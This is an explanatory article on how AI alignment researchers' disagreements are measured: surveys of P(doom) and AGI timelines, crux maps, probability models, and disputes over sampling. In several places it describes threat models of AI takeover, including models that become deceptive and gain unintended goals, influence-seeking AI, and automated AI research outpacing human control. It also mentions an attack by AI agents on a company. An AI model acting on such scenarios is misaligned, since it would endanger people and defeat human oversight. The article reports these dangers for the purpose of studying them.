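# Surveys, crux maps and formal models of disagreement among AI alignment researchers

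## What do alignment researchers disagree about, and how is it measured?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make advanced AI systems do what people intend. On the interview podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment theorist Paul Christiano defined an aligned AI as one that is "trying to do what you want it to do". This definition is about a system's aims, so it doesn't depend on how capable the system is. A wider group of people try to prevent AI catastrophes by other means, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or drafting rules for the companies that build them. The terms "alignment researcher" and "safety researcher" are both commonly used for anyone who does either kind of work.

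Alignment researchers take seriously the possibility that advanced AI will cause a disaster, but they disagree about how likely that is, how it would happen, how soon AI capable of it will exist, how hard it is to prevent and what would help. Some have tried to specify these disagreements by surveying the field, diagramming the claims that people's views depend on, or building models that assign probabilities to those claims.

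### The points in dispute

The most quoted disagreement is over "P(doom)", the informal name for the probability a person puts on AI causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat such a catastrophe as close to certain if anyone builds superhuman AI. A critical essay, *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, puts the probability of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6 percent. It gives a separate figure, about 8 percent, for AI bringing about extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. Both figures belong in P(doom) as defined here, but the essay uses the name only for the smaller one.

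People also define "doom" differently. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, separates four outcomes: extinction; near-extinction, with a drastically smaller population for thousands of years; a loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices; and a loss of political control to AI systems that still leave people a good deal of freedom in private life. It counts the first three as failures to survive. Someone who also counts the fourth will tend to report a higher probability of doom, even if they have the same expectations about future events.

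Researchers also disagree about threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how AI could lead to catastrophe. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, describes one family of them in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), in which a model learns to act on its own, picks up goals nobody intended, and becomes deceptive along the way. Cappelen and colleagues describe two others. In one, a terrorist group uses a powerful system as a weapon. In the other, millions of AIs no smarter than people run much of the economy and the weapons, then come into conflict with humans. A defence against one of these threats may be useless against another; for example, perfect obedience would not stop a model from helping a terrorist who controls it.

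Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive are hard to compare because forecasters define it differently. AGI is AI that can do most or all of the work people can do, but each forecaster sets the threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the US research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), defines it as AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. Some survey questions are instead about machines that outperform humans at every task. Other definitions depend on how independently a system pursues goals, whether it can automate AI research, or whether it speeds up economic growth tenfold. A forecast may also refer to the first such system in a laboratory, to its widespread use, or to visible effects on jobs and productivity. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a researcher who expects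 AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

Researchers who agree on a definition of AGI still disagree about whether current designs can reach it with more computing power and data, or whether it will take new ideas. They also disagree about what happens next, which is called "takeoff". If AI systems can do most AI research, years of progress might fit into months, perhaps inside a company and out of public view. If bottlenecks in hardware or data slow progress, people would have time to notice problems and respond.

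The two camps disagree about how hard alignment is, and they can draw opposite conclusions from the way today's chatbots are made. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit an AI safety job in December 2025, told Transformer in *No, alignment isn’t solved* that pretraining, in which a model learns from vast quantities of human writing, produces something that understands human values "fairly innately". He also expects developers to get many attempts at alignment and to learn from the failures. Those who want to halt development complain that the machine learning revolution behind ChatGPT has made alignment harder to work out, according to Kaste's report for the US broadcaster NPR, *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*.

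Individual views can also change a lot. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of AI-caused extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. Transformer reported that the lower figure assumed no further progress on alignment.

Researchers at the same company disagree about how hard alignment is. Leike's essay is subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable". A colleague's essay, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, is titled *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, and the colleague thanks Leike in it for his comments. The colleague considers most current language models pretty well aligned and is not mainly worried about them. Leike told Transformer in early 2026 that the field was still doing alignment "on easy mode" because its models were not yet really superhuman. Much of the dispute about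 difficulty is about what happens once they are.

Researchers disagree at least as much about remedies. Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban on building superintelligent AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies will not produce it without regulation. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks the size of the risk depends heavily on how hard the world tries to reduce it. Garriga-Alonso left his job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

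### Why one number is not enough

Suppose two invented researchers, Ana and Ben, each break the danger into three steps: extremely powerful AI arrives, its goals conflict with humanity's, and people fail to detect the problem and disable the system in time. This simplifies the four-part scheme that Cappelen and colleagues use. The probability of each step after the first is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, and multiplying the three probabilities gives the probability of catastrophe by this route.

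| | Ana | Ben in January | Ben in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely powerful AI arrives | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| Its goals conflict with ours, if it arrives | 40% | 75% | 40% |
| People fail to stop it, if the goals conflict | 50% | 80% | 5% |
| **P(doom)** | **18%** | **18%** | **1.8%** |

In January, Ana and Ben both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 18 percent, but for different reasons. Ana thinks powerful AI is nearly certain to be built and will probably turn out fine. Ben thinks it will probably never be built, but would probably end badly if it were. Suppose a laboratory then builds a system that is undoubtedly powerful AI. Ana's estimate rises to 20 percent, while Ben's rises to 60 percent.

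In another scenario, Ben has come to agree with Ana about the first two steps by June, but he has also become convinced that people would almost always catch a hostile system and switch it off. They now disagree about one premise instead of three, yet their P(doom) estimates differ by a factor of ten. Anyone who tracked only P(doom) would conclude that they agreed in January and no longer do.

People with the same P(doom) can have reason to do different things, depending on how they think humanity is most likely to survive. In an example from Cappelen and colleagues, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. People who see a ban as the main hope therefore have some reason to work on "accident leveraging",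 which means raising the chance that an accident or a near miss leads to a ban. (The philosophers do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, because preventing a given accident may barely affect the odds of a ban, and the harm it would do is real.) People whose main hope is that AI systems will have tolerable goals have reason to fund alignment research, and perhaps to treat such systems as partners with rights. People who trust in oversight should fund tools that detect and disable misbehaving models.

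### Three instruments

In a survey, many people answer the same questions. The results can show the spread of opinion across a group and, if the organisers repeat the survey, how opinion changes. They usually don't include the reasoning behind the answers. If Ana and Ben had filled in a one-question survey in January, the organisers would have recorded 18 percent twice and reported perfect agreement. The answers also depend on who replies and how the organisers word the question. Even experts can only give opinions about something that has never happened, and Sarma and colleagues note that AI experts, despite their technical knowledge, have no track record of predicting AGI.

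Long interviews capture some of the reasoning behind researchers' views but don't produce reliable statistics. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a study based on 17 loosely structured conversations, acknowledges that its participants were not a representative sample and that the interviewer's framing probably affected what they said. If five people held a view, the other twelve did not necessarily reject it.

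The second instrument starts from the idea of a crux, a claim that would change a person's view if they changed their mind about the claim. The term comes from *Double Crux*, a method for working through disagreements developed by the Center for Applied Rationality, a US training organisation. In the standard example, two people disagree about whether it is safe to swim in a lake. One believes the lake has crocodiles and the other does not. If each would switch sides on learning they were wrong about the crocodiles, they can stop arguing about swimming and check the lake.

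A crux map applies this to a whole debate. It is a diagram of contested claims, with lines showing how each bears on the others and on the conclusion. On a map of the three steps above, Ana and Ben could have marked where they disagreed, and would have seen in January that they disagreed at every step. Identifying a crux can suggest what evidence to look for. But a map alone does not show how many people hold a position or how confident they are, and whoever draws it decides which claims appear.

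Probability models, such as the very small one in the table above, add numbers to such a structure. Two people can change one input at a time to see which of their differences matter to the result, and neither can keep an assumption hidden for long. The inputs are still judgments, though, and the arithmetic can make them look more precise than they are. Sarma and colleagues, reviewing related models that forecast AGI from trends in computing power, warn that modest changes to some inputs shift the predicted date by decades. A model can also be wrong because its builder left something out. Ana and Ben's table has no row for the terrorist group, so their 18 percent implies a probability of zero for that route.

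### Who counts as an alignment researcher

Anyone measuring disagreement among alignment researchers must first decide whom to ask. Unlike medicine or law, alignment research has no licence, standard degree or membership list, and even the terms that might define the field are disputed. *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (Axios, 2024) described "AI safety" as a phrase that everyone supports but whose meaning changes with the speaker. The illustration for NPR's guide to the factions, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), put the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton alongside the political strategist Steve Bannon.

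AI authors, meaning researchers who have published at a leading AI venue, are easier to survey than safety researchers because conference programmes list their names, but most of them do not work on safety. To reach those who do, a study can invite the staff of known safety organisations. That misses academics who do relevant work under another label, and it includes employees whose jobs have little to do with safety. A study can also identify researchers by their output. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) drew on a search through alignment papers on the main preprint server, every post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for the field) and a year's worth of Twitter. This method finds people whatever their employer, but only if they publish.

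Organisers can also choose whom to ask. The "panel of 15 alignment researchers" behind *Community polls on alignment controversies II* included the blogger Scott Alexander and the philosopher Jeff Sebo. Both may have well-informed views, but many readers will take "alignment researchers" to mean people who train and test models, and will interpret the results accordingly.

Each of these choices affects the results, because membership is correlated with opinion. People who think the danger is slight seldom make a career of preventing it, so a sample of safety staff leans towards the worried from the outset. This selection bias can get worse over time. Garriga-Alonso, for example, became more optimistic, no longer saw a use for his job, and resigned. A survey that drew its names from staff lists would have included him before he left but not afterwards. The remaining staff would then have looked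 a little more pessimistic, although none of them had changed their minds.

### Who uses the results

Surveys and maps of disagreement can help funders decide what to support. Government agencies and private philanthropies have to divide money between, for example, research on how models form goals and research on catching models that misbehave, and experts dispute the premises behind each. AI companies face similar choices when they set research priorities. Policymakers need to know how much warning they are likely to get and which safeguards specialists would defend. Researchers use surveys and maps to choose problems, and sometimes discover that their colleagues don't hold the views they had assumed.

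Sarma and colleagues consider a well-structured disagreement more useful to decision-makers than a consensus. They argue that decision-makers need to know whether experts differ about facts, theories or values. A forecast alone gives decision-makers little to act on, because knowing that an event has a 20 percent chance does not help an official work out whether a given policy would lower it to 10 percent. Sarma and colleagues add that people who accept the same forecast can still reach different conclusions. A government official and a venture capitalist, for example, may weigh the same security risk differently against the benefits of faster innovation.

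## How likely do safety researchers think an AI catastrophe is?

The most recent survey dates from February 2026. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, sent a questionnaire to attendees before its Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people it considers leaders and key thinkers on AI safety and threats to humanity's survival. Of those attendees, 59 agreed to have their answers published anonymously.

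The main question was "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median answer was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 percent, and the full range was 5 to 95 percent. More people answered in the twenties than in any other ten-point range. The mean is higher than the median because of a long tail of pessimists, including nine people (15 percent of the group) who answered 70 percent or more.

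The question does not mention AI, so a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that wiped out humanity would also count. One respondent thought full extinction would be fairly hard to cause and put most of the probability on indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. The 25 percent is therefore not quite a P(doom) as defined earlier, although most of the published comments are about AI.

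### What counts as disempowerment

Extinction is a fairly clear event, but the comments show that respondents took permanent disempowerment to mean different things. One did not count any future in which considered human preferences still have a major influence, even if humans as they exist today are gone. Another excluded a deliberate handover to a successor species that keeps many of our values. Someone who put extinction below 10 percent thought disempowerment was a significant possibility, but added that it might not make the future bad. A respondent sceptical of the term asked how much control most people have over their own time even today. People with the same expectations could therefore give very different answers, as with the four outcomes that Cappelen and colleagues separate.

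A researcher's estimate for AI takeover can also be much higher than their estimate for human extinction. In the online discussion of the results, Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35 percent. He mostly agreed with a guess by his colleague Ryan Greenblatt that a takeover would have about a 25 percent chance of causing human extinction within 300 years. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 9 percent chance of extinction by this route, and either 35 or 9 percent could be called a P(doom).

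### When they expect AGI

The organisers also asked in what year AGI would have a 50 percent chance of existing. They defined AGI as a system or collection of systems that can fully automate more than 90 percent of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing each job better and more cheaply than a human worker. Respondents were to judge when this would be feasible, even if employers had not yet adopted it.

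The median answer was 2033 and the mean was 2034. Half the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and none was earlier than 2027 or later than 2045. The 48 people who answered an optional question about the year with a 25 percent chance gave a median of 2030. Several respondents said they gave later dates because the question included manual work, and robots lag behind software. One would have answered one to three years earlier if the question had been only about computer jobs.

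People who expected AGI sooner tended to think a catastrophe was more likely, but the link was weak. The correlation between expected date and estimated risk was r = −0.25, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means a perfect one, with later dates going with lower risk. The dates account for about 6 percent of the variation in risk estimates (r²). With only 59 people, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to just above zero, so the correlation could be due to chance.

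The distant deadline of 2100 may be part of the reason. Even the latest answer, 2045, leaves 55 years before then, so someone who expects AGI in 2030 allows only a little more time for a catastrophe than someone who expects it in 2040. Ana and Ben, the invented researchers of the previous section, first disagreed about whether powerful AI would arrive at all. The Summit's attendees seem to agree that it will, but their estimates of the chance of catastrophe still range from 5 to 95 percent.

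### The dispute over the sample

Critics soon questioned how well the 59 people represented the field. One wrote that the organisers had selected heavily for a cluster of opinion centred on effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and on two shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. The critic estimated that this cluster accounts for perhaps 30 percent of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. The critic also complained of an echo chamber. Before the survey, attendees had received memos by prominent members of the cluster, several of which urged more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power. The survey then found strong support for more work on that danger.

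An organiser replied that selecting for concern about existential risk was fair at an event on the subject. The organiser conceded that popular memos had stressed AI-enabled takeovers by humans and that some people had read them before answering the survey, but said that attendees had soon determined by voting which memos were prominent. The organiser added that many attendees had probably completed the survey before reading any memos, but did not have full data on the timing.

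The complaint about memos bears mostly on the survey's questions about priorities. It gives less reason to doubt the risk estimates, since a memo about which danger deserves more money need not change anyone's view of the total danger. The complaint about invitations does affect them. Another critic named five groups that fall outside the cluster:

- the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, and its allies
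- campaigners for a pause in AI development
- academic machine learning researchers
- people who study how many AI systems and institutions interact
- a group around Anthropic

An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five had decent representation.

The estimates would probably have been higher with more guests from MIRI or the pause campaign, and lower with more academics. With more of both, the answers would almost certainly have been more spread out, though the median could have moved either way. The same goes for the AGI dates. One commenter pointed out that people who think AGI is very far off have less reason to become AI safety leaders, and that those who work on the harms of present-day AI often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend a "summit on existential security".

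The critic who listed the five groups also thought the event was too large. In the critic's view, each group has only a few leading thinkers, and averaging their answers with those of less influential guests hides what the leaders believe. A better test of diversity would be whether the event invited each group's fiercest critics of the consensus.

### An earlier survey, from 2021

Five years earlier, Bensinger (2021), in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, put two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. The first asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity did not do enough technical AI safety research. The second asked how likely the same outcome was as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

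Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent the survey directly to its research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives passed it on to colleagues at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and the funder Open Philanthropy. The figure of 117 is approximate. At OpenAI, for instance, the representative posted the survey in a chat channel with 85 members and guessed how many fitted the description.

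Forty-four people answered, a response rate of about 38 percent. The median was 20 percent on the first question and 30 percent on the second, and the means were about 30 and 40 percent. Answers to the second question varied a good deal by employer:

| Employer | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI (5 people) | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| All named employers except MIRI (22 people) | 28% | 26% |
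| No employer given (17 people) | 45% | 35% |
| Everyone (44 people) | 40% | 30% |

Five respondents from MIRI raised the mean estimate from about 35 percent to 40 percent, and some of the 17 who named no employer may have worked there too. Nobody named DeepMind as an employer, so the survey cannot show what its staff thought.

Many respondents called their numbers uncertain or unstable, and some gave a second number for a different reading of the question. One answered 50 percent to the second question but said that the most plausible narrow reading would lower this to about 15 percent. Another was unsure whether "drastically less" covered only disasters or also wonderful futures that could have been even better, and gave a number in between. At the extremes, one person answered about 2 percent to both questions and another answered 98 and 96 percent. The person who answered 2 percent thought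 AGI about 94 percent likely, so the low estimate did not come from doubting that AGI would arrive.

The first question was particularly hard to answer. Respondents were asked in a note to compare the expected future with one in which humanity makes an enormous effort on technical safety, such as ten thousand top researchers working for 200 years of subjective time. Because of this note, a reader of a companion post, *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*, lowered their answer to 4 percent. The reader thought that researchers with that much time would also end up doing philosophy and political science, and would notice that the biggest remaining problems were no longer technical.

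### Why the two surveys don't show a trend

The 30 percent median from 2021 and the 25 percent median from 2026 come from questions about different outcomes, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that safety researchers became less worried. The 2021 question had no deadline, while the 2026 question stopped at 2100. In 2021 people could also count a future in which humanity survives and stays in charge but achieves only a small part of its potential, which would not count in 2026. On the other hand, the 2026 question covered catastrophes from every cause, including a terrorist's use of an AI system that worked exactly as intended, which the second 2021 question left out.

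The people surveyed also differed. Bensinger looked for researchers at particular organisations, while the Summit's organisers invited leaders from a wider field, including people who run organisations or work on policy.

Another survey from 2021 shows how much such choices can matter. Its organisers approached four of the same organisations along with many others, got 75 answers, and announced their results within weeks of Bensinger's. They asked about existential catastrophe due to AI of any kind, including misuse. This is broader than Bensinger's second question, so the answers should have been higher, but the median was 10 percent, about a third of Bensinger's, and the mean was 23 percent. Of the 43 respondents who named an employer, 1 worked at MIRI, compared with 5 of 27 in Bensinger's survey. The field's P(doom) is very unlikely to have changed by a factor of three in a few weeks.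 The difference between 2021 and 2026 is smaller than that, and is no better evidence of a change.

### Estimates that researchers have given in public

The Summit survey also predates the events that made AI risk front-page news, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face in July 2026. No later survey has replaced it, but many safety researchers have since given their own estimates in public.

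Many public statements about the risk of catastrophe followed Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation in September. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected posts supporting him from current and former staff of the leading companies, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Later that month, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave an estimate of the risk in a video for a campaign by the nonprofit Palisade Research, which The Jerusalem Post covered in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

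Paul Christiano has given several estimates of the likelihood of an AI catastrophe. He gave the first in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports another from a November lecture in Toronto, and he gave one more a week later in a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

| Who and when | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
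| Hubinger, September | AI kills all humans | 10 years | More than 10% |
| Nanda, September | Human extinction | None reported | At least 10% |
| Christiano, September | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 1 year | 4% |
| Christiano, September | The same | 3 years | 15% |
| Christiano, early November | AI takeover, if development goes as fast as possible | 3 years | "Something like a coin flip" |
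| Christiano, mid-November | AI takeover | 1 year | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |

Christiano's three-year figures of 15 percent and, two months later, 50 percent are not directly comparable, because the 50 percent applies only if nobody slows down. Christiano hopes that governments will force a slowdown. Someone who accepts the 50 percent figure, thinks there is an even chance of a slowdown, and puts the risk at 10 percent with a slowdown would have an overall estimate of 30 percent (half of 50 plus half of 10).

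It's also unclear how much Christiano's one-year estimate has changed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported the podcast remark as a firmer number than Christiano gave. His September estimate of 4 percent is already closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent in ratio terms. Christiano did sound more alarmed in November, when he told Patel that the risk would be significantly above 10 percent if developers took no precautions that slowed them down much. But he had warned in September that his numbers conveyed roughly how big he thought the problem was and did not come from a model that gives precise or stable estimates.

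Press reports can also confuse these outcomes. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, counted Christiano among those backing a warning of extinction, but Christiano's statement was about permanent loss of control, after which, he wrote, "most people could die". Hubinger and Nanda were talking about everyone dying, and they gave minimums, so their figures can't be averaged with his.

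### Why these numbers are not a sample

Unlike a survey, Coxon's post has no response rate, because nobody knows how many researchers saw it, disagreed and said nothing. Those who replied were mostly agreeing with a warning. Zeteo was looking for experts who had warned of the danger, and Palisade was gathering testimony from people who were worried. A researcher who puts the risk at 1 percent had little reason to take part in any of these.

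Lists of estimates also leave out people who won't give a number. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he did not know his probability of literal extinction, but thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to find a safe path at the current pace. Someone who gives estimates often can appear several times, as Christiano does in the table above.

The most widely circulated figures are often extreme. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) quoted the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99 percent, which is higher than anyone's in the Summit survey. Scribner also quoted Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer but not a safety researcher, who considered doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who had recently estimated 10 to 20 percent but called all such estimates a "wild guess".

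Researchers may also give different estimates when they speak under their own names. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press and express more fear in private. If so, anonymous surveys should produce higher estimates than public statements. Bensinger's survey did, according to a reader who had collected about 15 earlier estimates and found that its averages would rank around fourth from the top. But the same reader noted that three earlier anonymous surveys had produced lower figures on roughly similar questions, so anonymity can't be the whole explanation.

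Insiders' impressions of their colleagues are not a good substitute for a survey either. Anna Wang, who works at Anthropic, wrote in September that Coxon's view was common among her peers, and she may well be right. But in 2017 Bensinger, who knew the field well, predicted that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a catastrophe from unsolved technical problems above 10 percent. Bensinger repeated the claim in 2021 and then surveyed them. Of the 19 respondents who identified themselves as technical or strategy researchers at those organisations, 11 (58 percent) put the chance above 10 percent.

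## Which dangers and research directions divide them?

People with the same P(doom) may expect quite different disasters. The most direct attempt to measure this disagreement is several years old.

### How a catastrophe would come about

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reported the views of 75 people who worked on AI safety or governance, 56 percent of the 135 invited in August 2020. This is the other 2021 survey mentioned earlier, whose estimates of the overall risk were much lower than Bensinger's. Individual estimates ranged from 0.1 to 100 percent, according to Scott Alexander's description of the unpublished full paper in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (Astral Codex Ten).

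The organisers then asked respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and to say how likely each of these scenarios was to have been the cause:

- Superintelligence: a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to take over the world, and the future contains very little of what people value.
- Influence-seeking AI: developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and once the systems are capable enough, humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
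- Easily measured goals: AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure in place of the ones people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
- War: humans fight a war that developments in AI have made worse, and the weapons they use cause the catastrophe.
- Misuse: someone's deliberate misuse of AI causes the catastrophe, outside a war of that kind.
- Other: anything else.

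The second and third scenarios come from an essay by Paul Christiano. Alexander illustrates the third with a robot police officer that is programmed to cut the crime rate and responds by making it very hard for people to report crimes.

The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each of the five named scenarios and 20 percent for "other". These medians don't show that researchers have no favourite, because a group in which everyone has one can produce much the same result. Suppose 60 researchers are split into six camps of ten, one for each option, and each camp gives its own option 50 percent and each of the others 10 percent. Then 50 of the 60 answers for any option are 10 percent, so all six medians are 10 percent, even though every researcher thinks one option is five times as likely as any other.

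The survey answers varied about as much as those in this example. On average, they lay 9 to 18 points from the mean, depending on the scenario, compared with 11 points in the example. Almost two-thirds of respondents gave 10 percent or less to at least three scenarios, but every scenario received 70 percent or more from at least one respondent. For superintelligence, the middle half of the answers ran from 5 to 20 percent.

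Respondents weren't very confident in these views. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds for a fair die). They also worried slightly more about dangers in their own line of work. Alexander read the graphs as showing that people in government and policy gave more weight to war and misuse, while technical people gave more to AI systems with the wrong goals, but the difference was only about 10 percent versus 15 percent.

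The median respondent gave the first three scenarios, in which AI systems end up in control, a combined probability of 50 percent. But 69 percent of respondents had lowered their estimate for superintelligence, the oldest of the three, since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues thought this might be because people now saw other disasters as more likely to come first.

The survey defined an AI catastrophe as any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Read literally, this includes a nuclear war in 2050 in a world that never built AGI, if a well-behaved AGI would have prevented the war. One critic objected that the definition wrongly conflated too much AI with too little. The organisers replied that better decisions about AI would avoid the catastrophe in both cases, but conceded that they should have spelled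 this out. They guessed that few respondents had thought of such cases, though one remembered being unsure whether to count them. Anyone who counted the war would have had to put it under "other", the largest category.

These probabilities are also hard to turn into a research budget. One reader, Maxime Riché, used them to estimate that research on cooperation was about half as important as research on the hardest form of alignment. Clarke objected that the scenarios overlap and that one line of work can affect several of them. Better cooperation, for instance, might make both war and misaligned AI less likely.

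### Rogue AI, or people with AI

In the February 2026 Summit survey, the organisers asked whether people working on existential risks should, "on the current margin", put more or fewer resources into each danger. The organisers scored the answers from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize lasting power, scored highest, with an average of +0.78. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more or much more work on it. "Better futures" work, which aims to make the long-term future go well if humanity survives, averaged +0.51. Misaligned AI takeover, the danger the field developed around, averaged −0.14.

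That slightly negative average came almost entirely from people who expect AGI later. Respondents who thought AGI at least 50 percent likely by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less.

A critic of the survey argued that respondents had read "on the current margin" in two ways. Some probably imagined the whole field growing and voted for more support for nearly everything, especially whatever seemed neglected. Others probably imagined a fixed budget, in which more for one danger means less for another. Someone who thinks misaligned AI is the greatest danger but already gets most of the money would answer "more" on the first reading and "less" on the second. One respondent wrote that all the issues deserved much more support and that their answers mostly reflected which ones seemed most neglected. So the −0.14 is poor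 evidence that attendees had stopped fearing a misaligned AI takeover.

In written comments, one respondent wanted less effort on AI-enabled bioterrorism, because national security agencies will probably deal with it, and more on authoritarian takeover, because it might start in those same agencies. Another wanted a separate category for slowing or pausing AI development, with "much more" spent on it. This respondent accepted that a pause would be hard to achieve but thought every plan for going ahead at full speed looked fragile.

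### AI that does AI research

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They asked about AI systems that take over the work of AI researchers, a danger common to all these scenarios. Eleven of the researchers were current or former staff of leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five worked at nonprofits, startups or other technology companies.

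Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, participants argued that it would amplify every other AI risk, and in 17 they feared that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. In six, they worried that power would concentrate in whichever company or country automated AI research first. Half of the 20 participants with a clear view on deployment expected companies to keep systems that automate AI research for internal use, where outsiders would find it hard to check on them.

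The figure of 20 out of 25 is weak evidence of what the field as a whole thinks. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 14 percent agreed to an interview. They found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Most had therefore thought about the subject more than a typical AI researcher has. But the interviewers did look for people who disagreed, which makes the sample more useful for finding out why views differ.

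Researchers disagreed most about an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI systems designs a better one, faster each time, until the process can run without people. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements. Academics more often expected major obstacles that only new ideas could overcome, and were more sceptical about explosive growth.

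Only two participants clearly rejected the premise that AI systems could recursively improve themselves, so most of the disagreement was about speed and limits. Participants mentioned shortages of computing power in 11 interviews and data in five. In 15, they distinguished carrying out experiments from having good ideas for them, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce a groundbreaking idea, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will be groundbreaking.

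Participants offered several explanations for the divide between companies and universities. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had watched one argument against rapid progress after another turn out false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which anyone who raises the possibility of an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some company researchers said that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies, so this alone could produce the divide. Sceptics added that the companies have a reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors.

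There were exceptions on both sides. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher expected change to be gradual and easy to observe. Some of the sceptics may have changed their minds since the interviews, when participants thought AI systems could handle software tasks that take a person one or two hours and mentioned 40-hour tasks as a future milestone.

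Participants also disagreed about "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. A forecaster said that the more precisely someone defines a red line, the less it has to do with the risk they are worried about. Almost all participants favoured transparency measures, such as mandatory reporting.

### Which research looks promising

In spring 2024, the company AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers about the technical work they would back. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports about 125 respondents, nearly all recruited through a post on LessWrong, an online forum that many safety researchers read.

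Respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and interpretability, which studies how a model works inside. Practical methods for making existing models less deceptive or their goals more robust ranked next. Getting AI systems to solve the alignment problem themselves was less popular, and theoretical work, such as designing provably safe systems, was the least popular. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, reported a similar ranking among its applicants and prospective mentors that summer.

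Although respondents were enthusiastic about particular methods, they generally thought that alignment research was not on track to solve the problem before AGI and that existing work left large gaps. More than 60 percent supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Berg and colleagues suspect that evaluations and interpretability are popular because they offer quick, measurable and prestigious results. This is AE Studio's interpretation, which it did not ask respondents about, and its own interest is in neglected approaches.

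One reader of AE Studio's longer write-up, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, had given up halfway through the questionnaire and guessed that those who finished it were mostly junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80 percent of respondents had funding for their work and about 75 percent had done it for more than a year. It also found that stricter inclusion rules did not significantly change the main results. This largely answers the worry about experience, but regular LessWrong readers may still think differently from other researchers.

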